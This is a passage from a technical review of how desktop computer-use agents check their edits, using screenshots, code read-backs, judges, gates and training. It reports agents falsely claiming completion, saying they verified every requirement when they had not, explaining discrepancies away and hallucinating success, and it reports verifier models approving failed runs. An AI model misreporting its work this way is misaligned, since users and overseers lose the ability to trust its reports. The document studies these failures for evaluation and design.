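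In the second run, the model instead used the GUI to add a note to the second slide of a presentation and make the title bold. It then read the saved file with code and confirmed that both changes were there. The screen could show that the title was bold, but not whether that change had been saved to disk.

Together, these runs suggest that an edit should be checked by a different method from the one that made it. Code is better for checking exact values and whether a file was saved, while the screen is better for checking how the document looks.

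Yang and colleagues also examined 30 OS-Helix runs on tasks that span several applications. In 22 of them, the model used one method to check or repair the work of the other. In one partly successful run, it inspected an image it had prepared for a slide and corrected the image's position. The researchers picked the 30 runs as representative examples, so 22 out of 30 isn't an estimate of how often this happens in general. It isn't an error rate either, since a check may find nothing wrong.

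In one failed run, the model found a PDF in the browser, but when it filled in the spreadsheet with code, it wrote a different link that it had never verified. Looking at the final spreadsheet would not have revealed the error, because a link in a cell looks much the same whether it is right or wrong. To catch it, the model would have had to open the link or compare it with the address in the browser.

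### How often code edits go wrong

OS-Symphony's reflection agent flagged 20 Code Errors, the only published count for these systems. That is 0.3% of all steps, but this figure understates how often it flags calls to the code agent, because the flag applies only after such a call.

There can't have been more than about 950 code calls. Yang and colleagues report that clicks, keyboard shortcuts, typing and scrolling made up 83.9% of actions, and web searches another 0.6%. If all the remaining actions were code calls, the check raised roughly two flags per hundred calls. The true rate must be higher, because the remainder also includes drags, waits and the final "done" actions. If there were only 100 code calls, the rate would be 20 flags per hundred.

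A flag isn't a confirmed error, either. The number of real errors is

$$\text{errors} = 20 \times \frac{\text{share of flags that were right}}{\text{share of real errors that were flagged}}.$$

If 90% of the flags were right and the reflection agent noticed 50% of the real errors, there were 36 errors. If 50% of the flags were right and it noticed 90% of the real errors, there were about 11. Nobody has measured, for Code Errors, what share of the flags were right or what share of the real errors the agent noticed. The agent may also have flagged the same bad edit on several steps in a row.

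### Agents that never look

Four comparisons from 2026 show that agents working only through the command line can solve a large share of desktop tasks. These agents depend almost entirely on read-backs, so their results are a test of the argument for screen checks.

*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) tested two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on OSWorld-Verified without adding any special means of controlling the GUI. A coding agent can take a screenshot with a shell command, so this wasn't a strict test of working without seeing the screen. *WeaveBench* (2026) includes a stricter experiment on OSWorld, in which one agent never received an image and another, built on the same model, worked only through the GUI.

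In *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues gave graphical and command-line agents the same 440 tasks in 18 applications. The command-line agents used "skills", which are prepared commands for operating each application. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares the two approaches on 343 tasks selected as suitable for the command line.

| Source | Models | Command line | GUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Universal Digital Agents* | GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 78.7% |
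| *Towards Universal Digital Agents* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.9% | 78.0% |
| *WeaveBench* | Same model for both | 79.1% | 77.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Best agent of each kind | 48.2%, or 69.3% with added skills | 59.1% |
| *OpenComputer* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.2% | 73.0% |

The figures in the first and third rows are far apart although the tasks are nearly the same, and the scoring probably explains much of the gap. In *WeaveBench*, an AI judge, rather than OSWorld's scripts, scored both agents. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* also audited its command-line results, which raised Codex from 54.0% to 71.8% and Claude Code from 49.9% to 68.5%. It gives no audited figures for the GUI agents, so the audited scores don't show which approach was better.

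The command-line agents were also quicker. In *WeaveBench*, the blind agent needed 14.3 model calls per task, compared with 29.0 for the GUI agent. In *OpenComputer*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 141 seconds per task from the command line and 622 seconds through the GUI.

These results count against the strongest version of the argument for screen checks. The blind agent in *WeaveBench* solved 79.1% of the tasks, so a screen check could have fixed at most the other 20.9%, and only if every failure had been visible and repairable. Many failures have other causes. Zhou and colleagues raised their command-line success rate by 21 points by adding skills, which suggests that their agents often lacked a command they needed, and a screen check wouldn't have supplied it.

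The gap between the two columns doesn't measure the value of a screen check, because the GUI agents in these comparisons used the screen to do the work. None of the experiments tested an agent that edits with code and then looks at the result. Benchmark scores can also miss the kind of damage that a screen check is good at finding. For example, a script that compares cell values won't penalise an agent for deleting a text box.

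### The missing experiment

An ablation that keeps the code agent and removes only the screen check would test the check's effect directly. No published ablation appears to do this for Agent S3, CoAct-1, OS-Symphony or any similar system.

The closest substitute for direct evidence comes from coding agents. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested ways of making these agents check their work, partly on 18 visual tasks such as building a playable game. Human raters blindly compared each result with one from an agent without the added checks. Simply instructing the agent to display its work, try it out and fix any defects didn't help, and raters slightly preferred the results from the agent without the added checks, by a net 3.2 points.

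Review by a separate model did much better. Zhang and colleagues tried four forms of it, some of which required the reviewer to inspect the work visually, and raters preferred all four to the ordinary version, by 13.2 to 23.8 points. The visual requirement can therefore explain at most a 10.6-point difference between any two forms. Reviewers without that requirement still brought a clear gain, although they may sometimes have chosen to look. The poor result for plain instructions suggests that prompt rules like Agent S3's may also work poorly, but it comes from agents that write software, and some of the models couldn't see images and relied on another model's description.

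In *CUA-SWE* (2026), agents that happened to recheck a program through its GUI after their last edit succeeded more often than agents that didn't. The gap was smallest on games, with success rates of 16.6% and 12.8%, and largest on mobile apps, with 83.7% and 10.6%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because an agent whose program already works is more likely to get as far as trying it out.

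A proper ablation would need many runs. With Agent S3's standard deviation of 1.5 points and $n$ runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is $1.5\sqrt{2/n}$ points. A gain of two points would be twice the standard error with about five runs of the whole benchmark per version, and a gain of one point would need 18.

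## How the screen check goes wrong

Even an agent that opens the right file can misjudge what it sees. If it rejects a correct edit (a false alarm), it will redo finished work and may spoil it. If it accepts a wrong edit (a missed error), it hands the user a faulty file and reports that the task is done.

### Rejecting a correct edit

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare two Agent S3 runs of the same task. In one, Agent S3 verified that the "N/A" rows were hidden and stopped. In the other, the GUI agent failed to recognise the code agent's edit, concluded that the code agent had failed, and started hiding the rows itself through the interface. Hidden rows are easy to overlook because the main sign of them is a gap in the row numbers at the side of the sheet, and a stale view wouldn't show that gap.

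The researchers found this case while studying the Behavior Judge, the model that picks the best of Agent S3's ten attempts at each task. The judge can help only when some of the ten runs succeed and others fail, which happened on 159 OSWorld tasks with GPT-5. The 35 disputed cases mentioned earlier are the tasks on which the judge picked a run that the scripts had failed. Human reviewers agreed with the scripts on 12 of them. Four of the 12 were hand-off failures, in which the GUI agent overwrote an edit that it hadn't recognised. In the other eight, the model that describes each run for the judge misdescribed the screen.

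The four cases don't give an error rate for the screen check, because they don't show how many of the 3,610 runs (ten attempts at each of 361 tasks) included a bad hand-off. A bad hand-off was counted only if it ruined a run, another run of the same task succeeded, and the judge chose the ruined one. The judge was also biased towards such runs, because an agent that redoes the work by hand produces a long and plausible record of clicks, while a run in which the code agent does everything leaves little to describe.

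Other false alarms happen when something on the screen appears over the content being checked. Yang and colleagues describe an OS-Symphony run in which the mouse cursor covered the correctly updated text "T1". The reflection agent reported an error, which misled the orchestrator. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a model that had to judge whether the VLC media player was in full-screen mode. It answered no because it could see the menu and playback controls, but these can appear over a full-screen video. The benchmark's script compared the window size with the screen size. The model could have done the same, but it decided from the screenshot alone.

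Yang and colleagues also report that current models often fail to make out highlighting and overlapping windows. On visually complex tasks, this caused so many false alarms that OS-Symphony did better without its reflection agent.

### How often the alarms are right

Experts reviewed 100 GUI Error reports for Yang and colleagues and found about 90 of them correct. If the same share held for all 1,164 reports in the full run, about 116 were false alarms, or one for every three tasks. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the 100 steps by hand.

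The experts reviewed only flagged steps, so the result doesn't show how many errors the reflection agent missed. It also covers clicks and keystrokes rather than code edits, which are probably harder to judge because the screen may show an out-of-date version of the file.

In *StructAgent*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two verifiers for the final check on 354 OSWorld runs by an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B. One verifier used only screenshots, and the other also used structured evidence, such as files, command output, web addresses and the application's internal state. The screenshot verifier recognised 67% of the runs that had succeeded and wrongly marked the other third as failures. The verifier with structured evidence recognised 81%.

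Missed errors show up in the precision $P$, the share of accepted runs that were correct. It follows from the recall $R$ (the 67% and 81% above) and the F1 score, which combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}.$$

The F1 scores were 0.70 for the screenshot verifier and 0.76 for the verifier with additional evidence, which puts their precision at about 73% and 72%. More than a quarter of the runs that each verifier accepted had failed. The additional evidence therefore reduced wrong rejections of successful runs, but acceptances were no more reliable.

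### Missing an error in plain view

One of the eight misdescribed screens in the Agent S3 sample came from a request to make a photo's colours more vibrant. The run set the value to -17.0, which would make them duller. The model that describes runs for the judge missed the minus sign and reported 17.0. A GUI agent looking at the same screenshot would also have to notice that small minus sign, although this mistake wasn't made in the GUI agent's own check.

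OS-Symphony's reflection agent missed a similarly small difference, although its designers had tried to prevent such misses through the prompt. The task was to align text to the right, and the agent had aligned only part of it.

*OpenComputer* describes a spreadsheet in which an agent typed a long entry into one cell instead of filling two adjacent cells. The sheet looked almost correct, probably because spreadsheet programs let long text spill into an empty neighbouring cell. The mistake is hard to see when grid lines are thin or when the screenshot is shrunk before the model receives it.

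Sometimes the model can read the screen but accepts the wrong result. In a case from *Interactive Reward Agent*, a user asked for Chrome to warn them about harmful websites. The agent found the right group of settings but chose the wrong protection level from the two available, standard and enhanced. GPT-5.5, the judge, passed the run. Both levels give some warnings, so this is partly a disagreement about what the user wanted. But a checker that only tests whether the safety feature is on doesn't check which level the user wanted.

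### What the screenshot leaves out

Song and colleagues explain a weakness in CoAct-1's design with the example of the mistyped cell, which had scrolled out of view by the time the orchestrator got its screenshot. The example does not come from a counted set of failures. Evidence can also be out of view after a code edit if the GUI agent looks only at the top of a long table, or in a terminal window where earlier output has scrolled away. The agent can still find the missing evidence by scrolling.

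Other errors don't show even when the agent looks at the right part of the right window. Song and colleagues describe a request to hide all "\_\_pycache\_\_" folders in VS Code's file list. Python creates these folders to store compiled code. CoAct-1's Programmer changed the settings for the current workspace, but the task required a change to the user's settings, which apply to every project. Either change could hide the folders in the open project, so the window could look right in both cases. The difference might appear only when the user opened another project.

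A careful agent could have found this error on screen, because VS Code's settings page has separate tabs for user and workspace settings. But the agent would have needed to realise that the distinction mattered, and the Programmer had already overlooked it. Song and colleagues class the request as ambiguous.

Some settings have no visible effect until a particular event happens. CoAct-1 also failed a task to keep the cursor in VS Code's debug console during debugging, instead of letting it jump back to the editor. The Programmer never found the right setting. Even if it had, a screenshot of the idle editor wouldn't have confirmed the change, because the jump happens only when a running program stops at a breakpoint.

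*Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) gives a formal way to describe the problem. Let $Y = 1$ if the computer's full state satisfies the request and $Y = 0$ if it doesn't, and let $O$ be a screenshot of the active window. If a correct state and an incorrect state produce the same screenshot, a judge that sees only $O$ must give both the same verdict. Its lowest possible error rate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{P(Y=1 \mid O),\; P(Y=0 \mid O)\}\big].$$

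Suppose that 70% of the edits that produce a certain VS Code screenshot are in the right settings file. Judging from the screenshot alone, the agent does best to accept them all, and it will be wrong 30% of the time even if it reads the screenshot perfectly. To do better, the agent has to get more evidence by opening another page, triggering the behaviour or reading the file.

More evidence usually helps, but it can also mislead. Wu and colleagues reviewed 100 mid-run cases in which their two verifiers disagreed. The verifier with structured evidence was right in 63, the one with only screenshots was right in 31, and six were unclear. In one run, the agent appeared to have exported an image from a document, but the structured verifier found no matching file on disk. The screenshot verifier tended to be right when the structured evidence was out of date or came from checking something that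 only resembled the requirement.

### Agents that judge their own work

CoAct-1 bars its GUI Operator from checking its own work because the Operator sometimes hallucinated that it had already completed its task. Song and colleagues report a "significant hallucination rate" but give no figure.

Newer models still have this weakness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines 45 tasks that an agent running on Kimi K3 failed in Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of command-line work. The agent ended 35 of them with a final report, and each time it said it had verified every requirement. The sample exaggerates the problem, because an agent that had found a fault would probably have kept working. But in three cases the agent had noticed a discrepancy and explained it away, for example as a defect in its own test. A GUI agent can easily do the same, because it can blame any mismatch on a screen that hasn't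 refreshed.

In other cases, the agent has the evidence and doesn't use it. *RUIBench* (2026) had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex operate robots. When the agents falsely claimed to have finished, a fresh judge looked at the final camera images the agents had already received. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had made most of these claims without taking another look (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex). Camera images of a robot differ from screenshots of a spreadsheet, but the result shows that an agent can wrongly report success even when it has good evidence of the failure.

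### Agreement bias

A fresh judge also has biases. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) found in *Let's Think in Two Steps* that models judging an agent's work from images tend to approve it even when it is wrong. They called this agreement bias.

The researchers collected about 1,300 runs from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. The agent had succeeded on 22% of the OSWorld tasks and 47% of the VisualWebArena tasks. Each verifier received the whole run as a sequence of screenshots and actions, and labelled it a success, a partial success or a failure. They counted partial success as failure and compared the labels with the results of the benchmarks' scripts, after correcting clear faults in the VisualWebArena scripts.

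| Verifier | Failed runs rejected | Successful runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 86% |

Every model in this selection was better at recognising success than failure. The weaker ones approved most of the failed runs. They often wrote out reasons for approving them, so a plausible explanation from a verifier is little reassurance. For example, a verifier approved a purchase of the "cheapest" product although the agent had just taken the first search result.

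The effect on trust depends on how often the agent succeeds. In one OSWorld test, a verifier that reasoned step by step accepted 97% of successful runs and rejected 63% of failed ones. With the agent's success rate of 22%, the chance that an accepted run had really succeeded was

$$\frac{0.22 \times 0.97}{0.22 \times 0.97 + 0.78 \times 0.37} \approx 0.43.$$

More than half of the accepted runs had therefore failed. If the agent succeeded 75% of the time, about 89% of the runs accepted by the same verifier would be successes. That figure is probably too high, because Andrade and colleagues found that the bias was worse on runs by stronger agents.

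Some obvious fixes did little to reduce the bias. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts left the rejection rate on OSWorld almost unchanged, at 62%. If a model is more likely than not to approve a particular bad run, adding votes makes approval more likely. The bias persisted across 28 prompt templates and got worse when the only labels were success and failure. A verifier from a different model family had the same bias, which limits how much a separate judge can help.

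The direction of the bias may depend on the set-up. Wu and colleagues' screenshot verifier rejected a third of the successful runs, whereas the verifiers here rejected few. Andrade and colleagues' verifiers also judged recorded runs, so they couldn't scroll, reopen a file or click on a cell. A GUI agent can do all of these, so it could do better, but only if it uses them to check the work.

### What newer models have improved

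Stronger models catch more failures. GPT-5 rejected more than twice as many failed runs as Gemini 2.5 Lite. Longer reasoning raised the share of failed runs that Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected from 55% to 64%, but raised Qwen3-235B's share only from 51% to 53%, so longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem.

GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and models have since become much better at operating a screen. Claude Fable 5 scored 86% on OSWorld with the GUI alone, which it could hardly have done if it often misread menus and cell values. Missed minus signs and partly aligned paragraphs are therefore probably rarer than they were in the Agent S3 and OS-Symphony experiments, although nobody seems to have rerun those cases.

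The evidence that judgment has improved as much is weaker. GPT-5.5's approval of the wrong Chrome setting and the false reports from Kimi K3, Claude Code and Codex all come from studies published in the second half of 2026. No model can see a state that the screenshot doesn't show.

### Zooming, scrolling and exact checklists

OS-Symphony's prompt instructs the orchestrator to enlarge the page when text is small or blurry. This should help when the agent zooms inside the application, because the application then redraws the text with more pixels. Agent S3's describing model already received an enlarged crop of the area around the pointer after each mouse action, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that zooming had little effect on details like the minus sign. Enlarging a crop adds no detail beyond what the original screenshot contains.

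A crop can also show the wrong part of the screen. OS-Symphony enlarges the area around a click only in the screenshot taken before the click, because the result often appears elsewhere. In a spreadsheet, the agent can avoid the problem by selecting the cell and reading its contents in the formula bar. That would also show when text that appears to fill two cells is one long entry.

Scrolling brings the rest of a document into view, but checking everything is slow. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a verifier that gathers more evidence only when it needs to. It starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the run. If these aren't enough to judge the run, it goes back to earlier screenshots, which might show a mistyped cell that has since scrolled out of view. If it still needs more evidence, it can inspect the computer directly through the shell, Python or the GUI.

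Comparing the screen before and after an action makes small changes easier to notice. *VisCritic* (2026) reports that such comparisons generally improved several GUI agents across five benchmarks and beat text-based checks in most settings. With ten GPT-5 Mini runs per task, Agent S3's judge reached 60.2% using descriptions of what each action had changed, compared with 56.8% using captions of individual screenshots. The enlarged crops may account for part of that gain. After a code edit, the useful "before" screenshot is the one from before the call to the code agent, because the screens in between mostly show the application closing and reopening.

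An exact checklist makes it harder to approve something that only looks right. *EchoPath* (2026) prompts its step verifier not to pass a text edit just because the requested words are visible. The verifier must also look for extra or missing characters, stale text and signs of unsaved changes, and it can't treat a running application as evidence of success. It can answer "pending" while an operation is still finishing, which should prevent some false alarms from screenshots taken too early.

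The best measurements are for a related method by Andrade and colleagues. The verifier first sees only the task and the initial screenshot, and describes what a good run should look like. It then judges the actual run against that description. With this method, GPT-4.1 Mini rejected 65% of failed runs, up from 40%, and GPT-5 rejected 87%, up from 78%. Some models also accepted fewer successful runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, went from accepting 94% to 88%.

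The method also helped agents while they were working. On OSWorld, an ordinary verifier raised an agent's success rate from 22% to 24%, and one that wrote its expectations first raised it to 27%. On VisualWebArena, the rates were 45% with no verifier, 46% with an ordinary one and 54% with the new method. In these live tests, false alarms occurred on 7.4% of tasks but turned only 0.8% of tasks from success to failure. They could do more harm after a code edit, because a GUI agent that redoes the work may overwrite a correct file.

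In a screen check, the GUI agent could similarly write down what the user's request requires before reading the code agent's report, so that a mistake in the checklist can't shape its expectations.

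## Independent judges, enforced checks and training

An agent can ignore even an exact checklist. In Agent S3, CoAct-1 and OS-Symphony, a prompt tells the agent to check the screen, but an agent that skips the check can still end the run. Designers have tried three stronger methods. A gate keeps the run going until a second model call accepts the agent's claim that the task is complete. A verifier with its own tools can look for evidence. Training changes how the model tends to behave.

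| Arrangement | What the designer can rely on | What still depends on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | A second model call reviews every claim of success | Whether the review is right |
| Verifier with tools | The verdict can use evidence that the run's screenshots don't show | What the verifier inspects and how it reads it |
| Training | Nothing in any single run, only better odds | Whether the agent checks at all |

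### A gate on every completion claim

VLAA-GUI, which appeared in April 2026, has a gate of this kind. Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) give its rules, prompts and results in a later revision of their paper, *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*.

At the first step, the GUI agent turns the request into one to three success criteria that it can confirm on screen, such as a file name in a list or the position of a switch. If a requirement isn't visible, the agent must choose a visible stand-in. If the request gives an exact value, such as a font size, the agent must later cite that value from the screen or the code agent's output.

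Let $b_t$ stand for what the agent has to go on at step $t$: the request, the history of the run, the latest screenshot and any tool results. With $K$ criteria, the gate rule is

$$\text{Gate}(b_t) = \begin{cases} \text{DONE} & \text{if the self-check passes all } K \text{ criteria and the interface is stable} \\ \text{CONTINUE} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent carries out this check itself because its prompt requires it, but the next check is enforced. When the agent answers DONE, a separate model call, the judge, receives the original request, the current screenshot and the recent history. To accept, the judge must find direct evidence for every requirement, visible confirmation of any saving, exporting or sending, and an interface that has stopped changing. The run ends as a success only if the judge accepts. Otherwise, the judge lists what is missing, and the agent continues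 with that list in its history.

The software also counts the verdict as a rejection if the judge accepts the claim but lists missing steps or uses a phrase such as "not sure".

In one run, the user wanted a barely visible slide number changed to red. The agent edited one master slide (a template that sets the look of other slides) and claimed completion. The judge rejected the claim because the number was still grey and the file was unsaved. The agent then searched for instructions, learned that a presentation can have several master slides, and found a second one it had missed. It fixed the colour and claimed completion again, but the judge rejected this claim too because the file was still unsaved. The judge accepted the third claim, after the agent pressed Ctrl+S.

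The judge can't click or scroll, so the GUI agent has to bring the evidence into view. This worked well in the slide example, but it works less well for a hidden setting, because whatever the agent shows in its place may look right even when the setting is wrong.

The gate applies to every claim of success, whether the agent worked by clicking, running code or both. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone checks a code edit on screen. The judge's prompt lets it accept the code agent's output as confirmation that a value was written, which Agent S3's prompt forbids. An edit to the wrong copy of a file could therefore pass if the printed output looked right. The published prompts also have no rule about restarting an application after a code edit. The judge reviews only claims of success, so the agent can still end the run without review by declaring the task impossible.

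### How much the gate helped

Han and colleagues ran VLAA-GUI on OSWorld with and without this component, which they call the Completeness-Aware Planner. The limit was 100 steps.

| | Sonnet 4.6, without | Sonnet 4.6, with | Gemini 3 Flash, without | Gemini 3 Flash, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 68.81% | 71.67% | 67.34% | 68.77% |
| False completion claims | 105 | 91 | 102 | 100 |
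| Share of all 361 tasks | 29.1% | 25.2% | 28.3% | 27.7% |
| Share of failed tasks | 95.5% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 86.2% |
| Completion claims that were right | 69.6% | 73.5% | 69.8% | 70.3% |

With Sonnet 4.6, the planner prevented a net 14 false claims. The judge still accepted 91 false claims, more than a quarter of all those it accepted. In nearly all failed runs, the agent still reported success at the end.

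The Gemini 3 Flash figures are harder to interpret. The share of failed tasks with a false claim fell by 5.7 points, but the number of false claims fell by only two. The percentages imply that failures rose from 111 to 116, which accounts for most of the fall in the share. Failures rose even though the success rate improved, possibly because some tasks give partial credit.

Some of the "false" claims were probably true. For *Agentic Reward Modeling*, human reviewers re-examined about 159 of another agent's runs that OSWorld's scripts had marked as failures, and agreed that 34 had succeeded. If the same share held for VLAA-GUI with Sonnet 4.6, about 19 of its 91 "false" claims would have been correct.

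The gain of 2.86 points with Sonnet 4.6 could also be due to chance. If VLAA-GUI's scores vary between runs as much as Agent S3's, which have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The result on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of 154 Windows tasks, is more convincing. Removing the planner lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 61.0% to 51.3%, a loss of about 15 tasks. Its score on office tasks fell most, from 35.0% to 13.9%.

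Han and colleagues also added the planner to CoAct-1 without changing the rest of that system. CoAct-1's score rose by 3.78 points, from 65.13% to 68.91%. The test used a fixed set of 60 OSWorld tasks, so the gain amounts to two or three tasks. This shows that the planner can work in another system, but gives only a rough idea of how much it helps.

None of these experiments separates the effect of the judge from that of the prompt. Removing the planner removes the success criteria, the self-check and the judge together. The gain might come mostly from writing down the criteria, which needs no enforcement. The coding-agent experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge matters more, since a separate reviewer helped there and plain instructions didn't. But VLAA-GUI's judge runs on the same model as its GUI agent, so it is likely to share that agent's misreadings as well as the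 general bias towards approval.

### A verifier that can look for itself

VAGEN, the verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (February 2026), starts after the run has ended and doesn't have to rely on what the working agent left on screen. A language model first summarises each step, keeping what the agent saw and did but dropping its plans and explanations. This prevents a confident but mistaken account from influencing the verdict.

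The verifier then checks the final screenshot and the summary, followed by earlier screenshots. If it is still unsure, it inspects the live machine, where it can use the shell, Python or the same GUI actions as the original agent. It returns a verdict of success or failure, with low, medium or high confidence.

Such a verifier could have caught CoAct-1's mistake with the hidden folders in VS Code by using a shell command to read both settings files. It could also have detected a stale view by comparing the open window with the file on disk.

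The evaluation compared VAGEN with judges that only read the record of a run, and with ProRe, an earlier system that also probes the machine. Every verifier used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and judged OSWorld runs by two agents, one based on the same model and the other on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker open model. The reference labels came from OSWorld's scripts, with the human corrections described above.

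| Evidence available to the verifier | Accuracy on Claude's runs | Accuracy on UI-TARS's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| Last 15 screenshots and all actions | 84.7% | 85.3% |
| Live machine, guided by claims drawn from the run (ProRe) | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Record of the run, then the live machine if needed (VAGEN) | 92.9% | 93.4% |

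The errors that matter most are failed runs accepted as successful. About 125 of Claude's runs actually failed. Based on the published precision and recall, VAGEN accepted roughly 14 of them, while the judge with 15 screenshots accepted roughly 31.

A further test measured what each tool contributed. Against the uncorrected script labels, VAGEN's accuracy on Claude's runs was 83.1% with all tools, 79.4% without GUI control, and 82.0% without the shell and Python. Operating the application therefore seems to have provided evidence that commands didn't, which supports checking the screen. But the agents under test worked mainly through the GUI, so the result may not carry over to code edits, where reading the file matters more.

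The verifier took 17.4 steps on average to judge one of Claude's runs, compared with 28.5 for the task itself. It read fewer screenshots than the judge that always received the latest ones (11.9 against 14.1) but wrote about 46% more text. Without live access, it took 6.4 steps and its accuracy was 4.6 points lower, at 78.5%.

VAGEN also needs a model strong enough to decide what to inspect with its tools. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested VAGEN's procedure on a model with four billion parameters. The procedure agreed with OSWorld's scripts on 65.3% of runs, compared with 71.5% for a screenshot judge that used the same model and a majority vote.

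Letting the verifier decline to answer can also reduce wrong acceptances. A different system with the same name, described in *VeriCUA* (2026), explores the application before it writes its checks and may abstain. On OSWorld it wrongly accepted 13.9% of failed runs, compared with 27.9% for an image-based judge. It reached a verdict on 78% of runs and was right on 88.7% of those. When the verifier abstains, a gate could send the agent back for more evidence or refer the question to the user.

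A verifier can change what it inspects. If it closes a window to look at the saved file, it may lose unsaved work that was part of the result. When VAGEN checks the same machine several times, its prompt tells it only to read, and a second model screens its actions. Limiting its permissions on the machine would be a firmer safeguard than relying on instructions and a model's judgment.

### What a verdict can guarantee

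VAGEN grades finished runs and doesn't stop an agent from claiming success. A designer could connect it to a gate, or use it to choose among several attempts. *Agentic Reward Modeling* derives the success rate for the second use. Suppose each of $N$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, and the verifier judges any attempt correctly with probability $a$. The system picks an accepted attempt at random, or any attempt if the verifier accepts none. The verifier accepts an attempt with probability $q = pa + (1-p)(1-a)$. A share $r = pa/q$ of the accepted attempts are right, and a share $s = p(1-a)/(1-q)$ of the rejected ones. The overall success rate is then

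$$r\,\big[1-(1-q)^N\big] + s\,(1-q)^N.$$

The first term covers the case where the verifier accepts at least one attempt, and the second covers the case where it rejects them all.

With $p = 0.3$ and $a = 0.9$, five attempts raise the success rate from 30% to about 70%. More attempts can't raise it above $r$, the verifier's precision, which is about 79%. With $a = 0.5$, the verifier doesn't improve the success rate. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it overestimates the success rate on hard tasks, which an agent may fail every time.

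A gate has a similar limit. It can return rejected work as often as the step budget allows, but extra attempts don't make its acceptances more reliable. They also give the judge more chances to accept work that contains an error.

### Training one model to use the screen and code

In OS-Helix, from October 2026, Yang and colleagues train a single model to choose between clicking and code, rather than correcting it from outside with a gate or a verifier. Adding a code tool without this training can lower performance. When they gave one to Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open model that had been working through the GUI, its OSWorld score fell from 34.17% to 32.68%.

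That is a difference of about five tasks, and the results differed for other models. The reasoning version of the same model rose from 39.08% to 42.88%. Qwen3.5-27B, the starting point for the main OS-Helix model, barely changed (46.61% and 46.50%), though it gained more than 15 points from code on WindowsAgentArena. These results suggest that adding a code tool doesn't reliably help, but the evidence that it does harm is weak.

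Training started with demonstrations. Yang and colleagues combined 45 applications with real files to create many different desktops. One agent explored each desktop and proposed a task with conditions for success. A separate agent wrote the grader, usually a script that inspects the final files or settings. The grader had to give the untouched desktop a score of zero, and another model reviewed both the task and the grader.

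Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the tasks with access to the screen and the shell. The researchers discarded malformed actions and runs that scored below 0.8, which left about 31,000 of 83,701 training samples. They added 40,000 general samples and trained the 27-billion-parameter model once on the combined set. Its OSWorld score rose from 46.50% to 62.75%. In a test on the older Qwen3-VL model, putting some failed runs back into the data lowered the score from 50.56% to 47.06%.

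Graders written by a model can be faulty. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that graders that reject everything caused 87.9% to 96.0% of wrong rejections, depending on which model wrote the graders. The untouched-desktop test can't detect such a grader, because an untouched desktop should score zero. In OS-Helix, it would mostly waste effort, because no run would pass and the task would supply no demonstrations. A grader that is too lenient is more dangerous, because it lets bad runs into the training data.

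The next stage was reinforcement learning, which trains the model to favour behaviour that earned a high reward. The model attempted each task eight times, and the only reward for a valid run was the grader's score for the final state, between 0 and 1. Actions that the software couldn't parse earned zero. The researchers used only script graders at this stage and favoured tasks that the model solved about half the time.

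### Why long programs distorted the training

The first attempt at reinforcement learning lowered the model's score from 62.75% to 60.47%, while code rose from 27.9% to 40.0% of its actions. Yang and colleagues traced this to the length of programs, which can take hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), while a click takes only a few.

Their training method, GSPO, compares the new version of the model with the version that produced the run. For action $k$, let $\bar\delta_k$ be the average change in the log-probability of its tokens, and let $n_k$ be the number of tokens. GSPO combines the $K$ actions in a training sample into one ratio $w$:

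$$\log w_{\text{GSPO}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}\,\bar\delta_k.$$

The ratio scales the update and determines when the method ignores a sample because the model has already moved far enough. Each action counts in proportion to its length, so a program can dominate the ratio. If a sample contains two clicks of 50 tokens each and a program of 400 tokens, the program has 80% of the weight.

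The correction, step-balanced GSPO, gives every action the same weight:

$$\log w_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar\delta_k.$$

The program in the example now has a third of the weight. With the same starting model, data and rewards, this version reached 66.44%, and code made up 26.1% of its actions. The change stopped the drift towards code, but it doesn't equalise every effect of length, because the full update also depends on the individual tokens.

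The estimated gain from reinforcement learning was 3.68 points, with a 95% interval of 0.93 to 8.33 from resampling the 361 tasks. That interval accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, repeated the training of a 35-billion-parameter agent with different data and random seeds. They estimate that a typical published improvement from a single run would have the wrong sign about a third of the time if results varied as much as theirs. The OS-Helix gain may well be real, but a few more training runs would make it much safer to rely on.

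### Do outcome rewards teach checking?

An OS-Helix grader scores only the final state. A run that edits a file correctly therefore gets the same score whether or not the model checks the edit. Checking raises the score only when it finds an error that the model then fixes.

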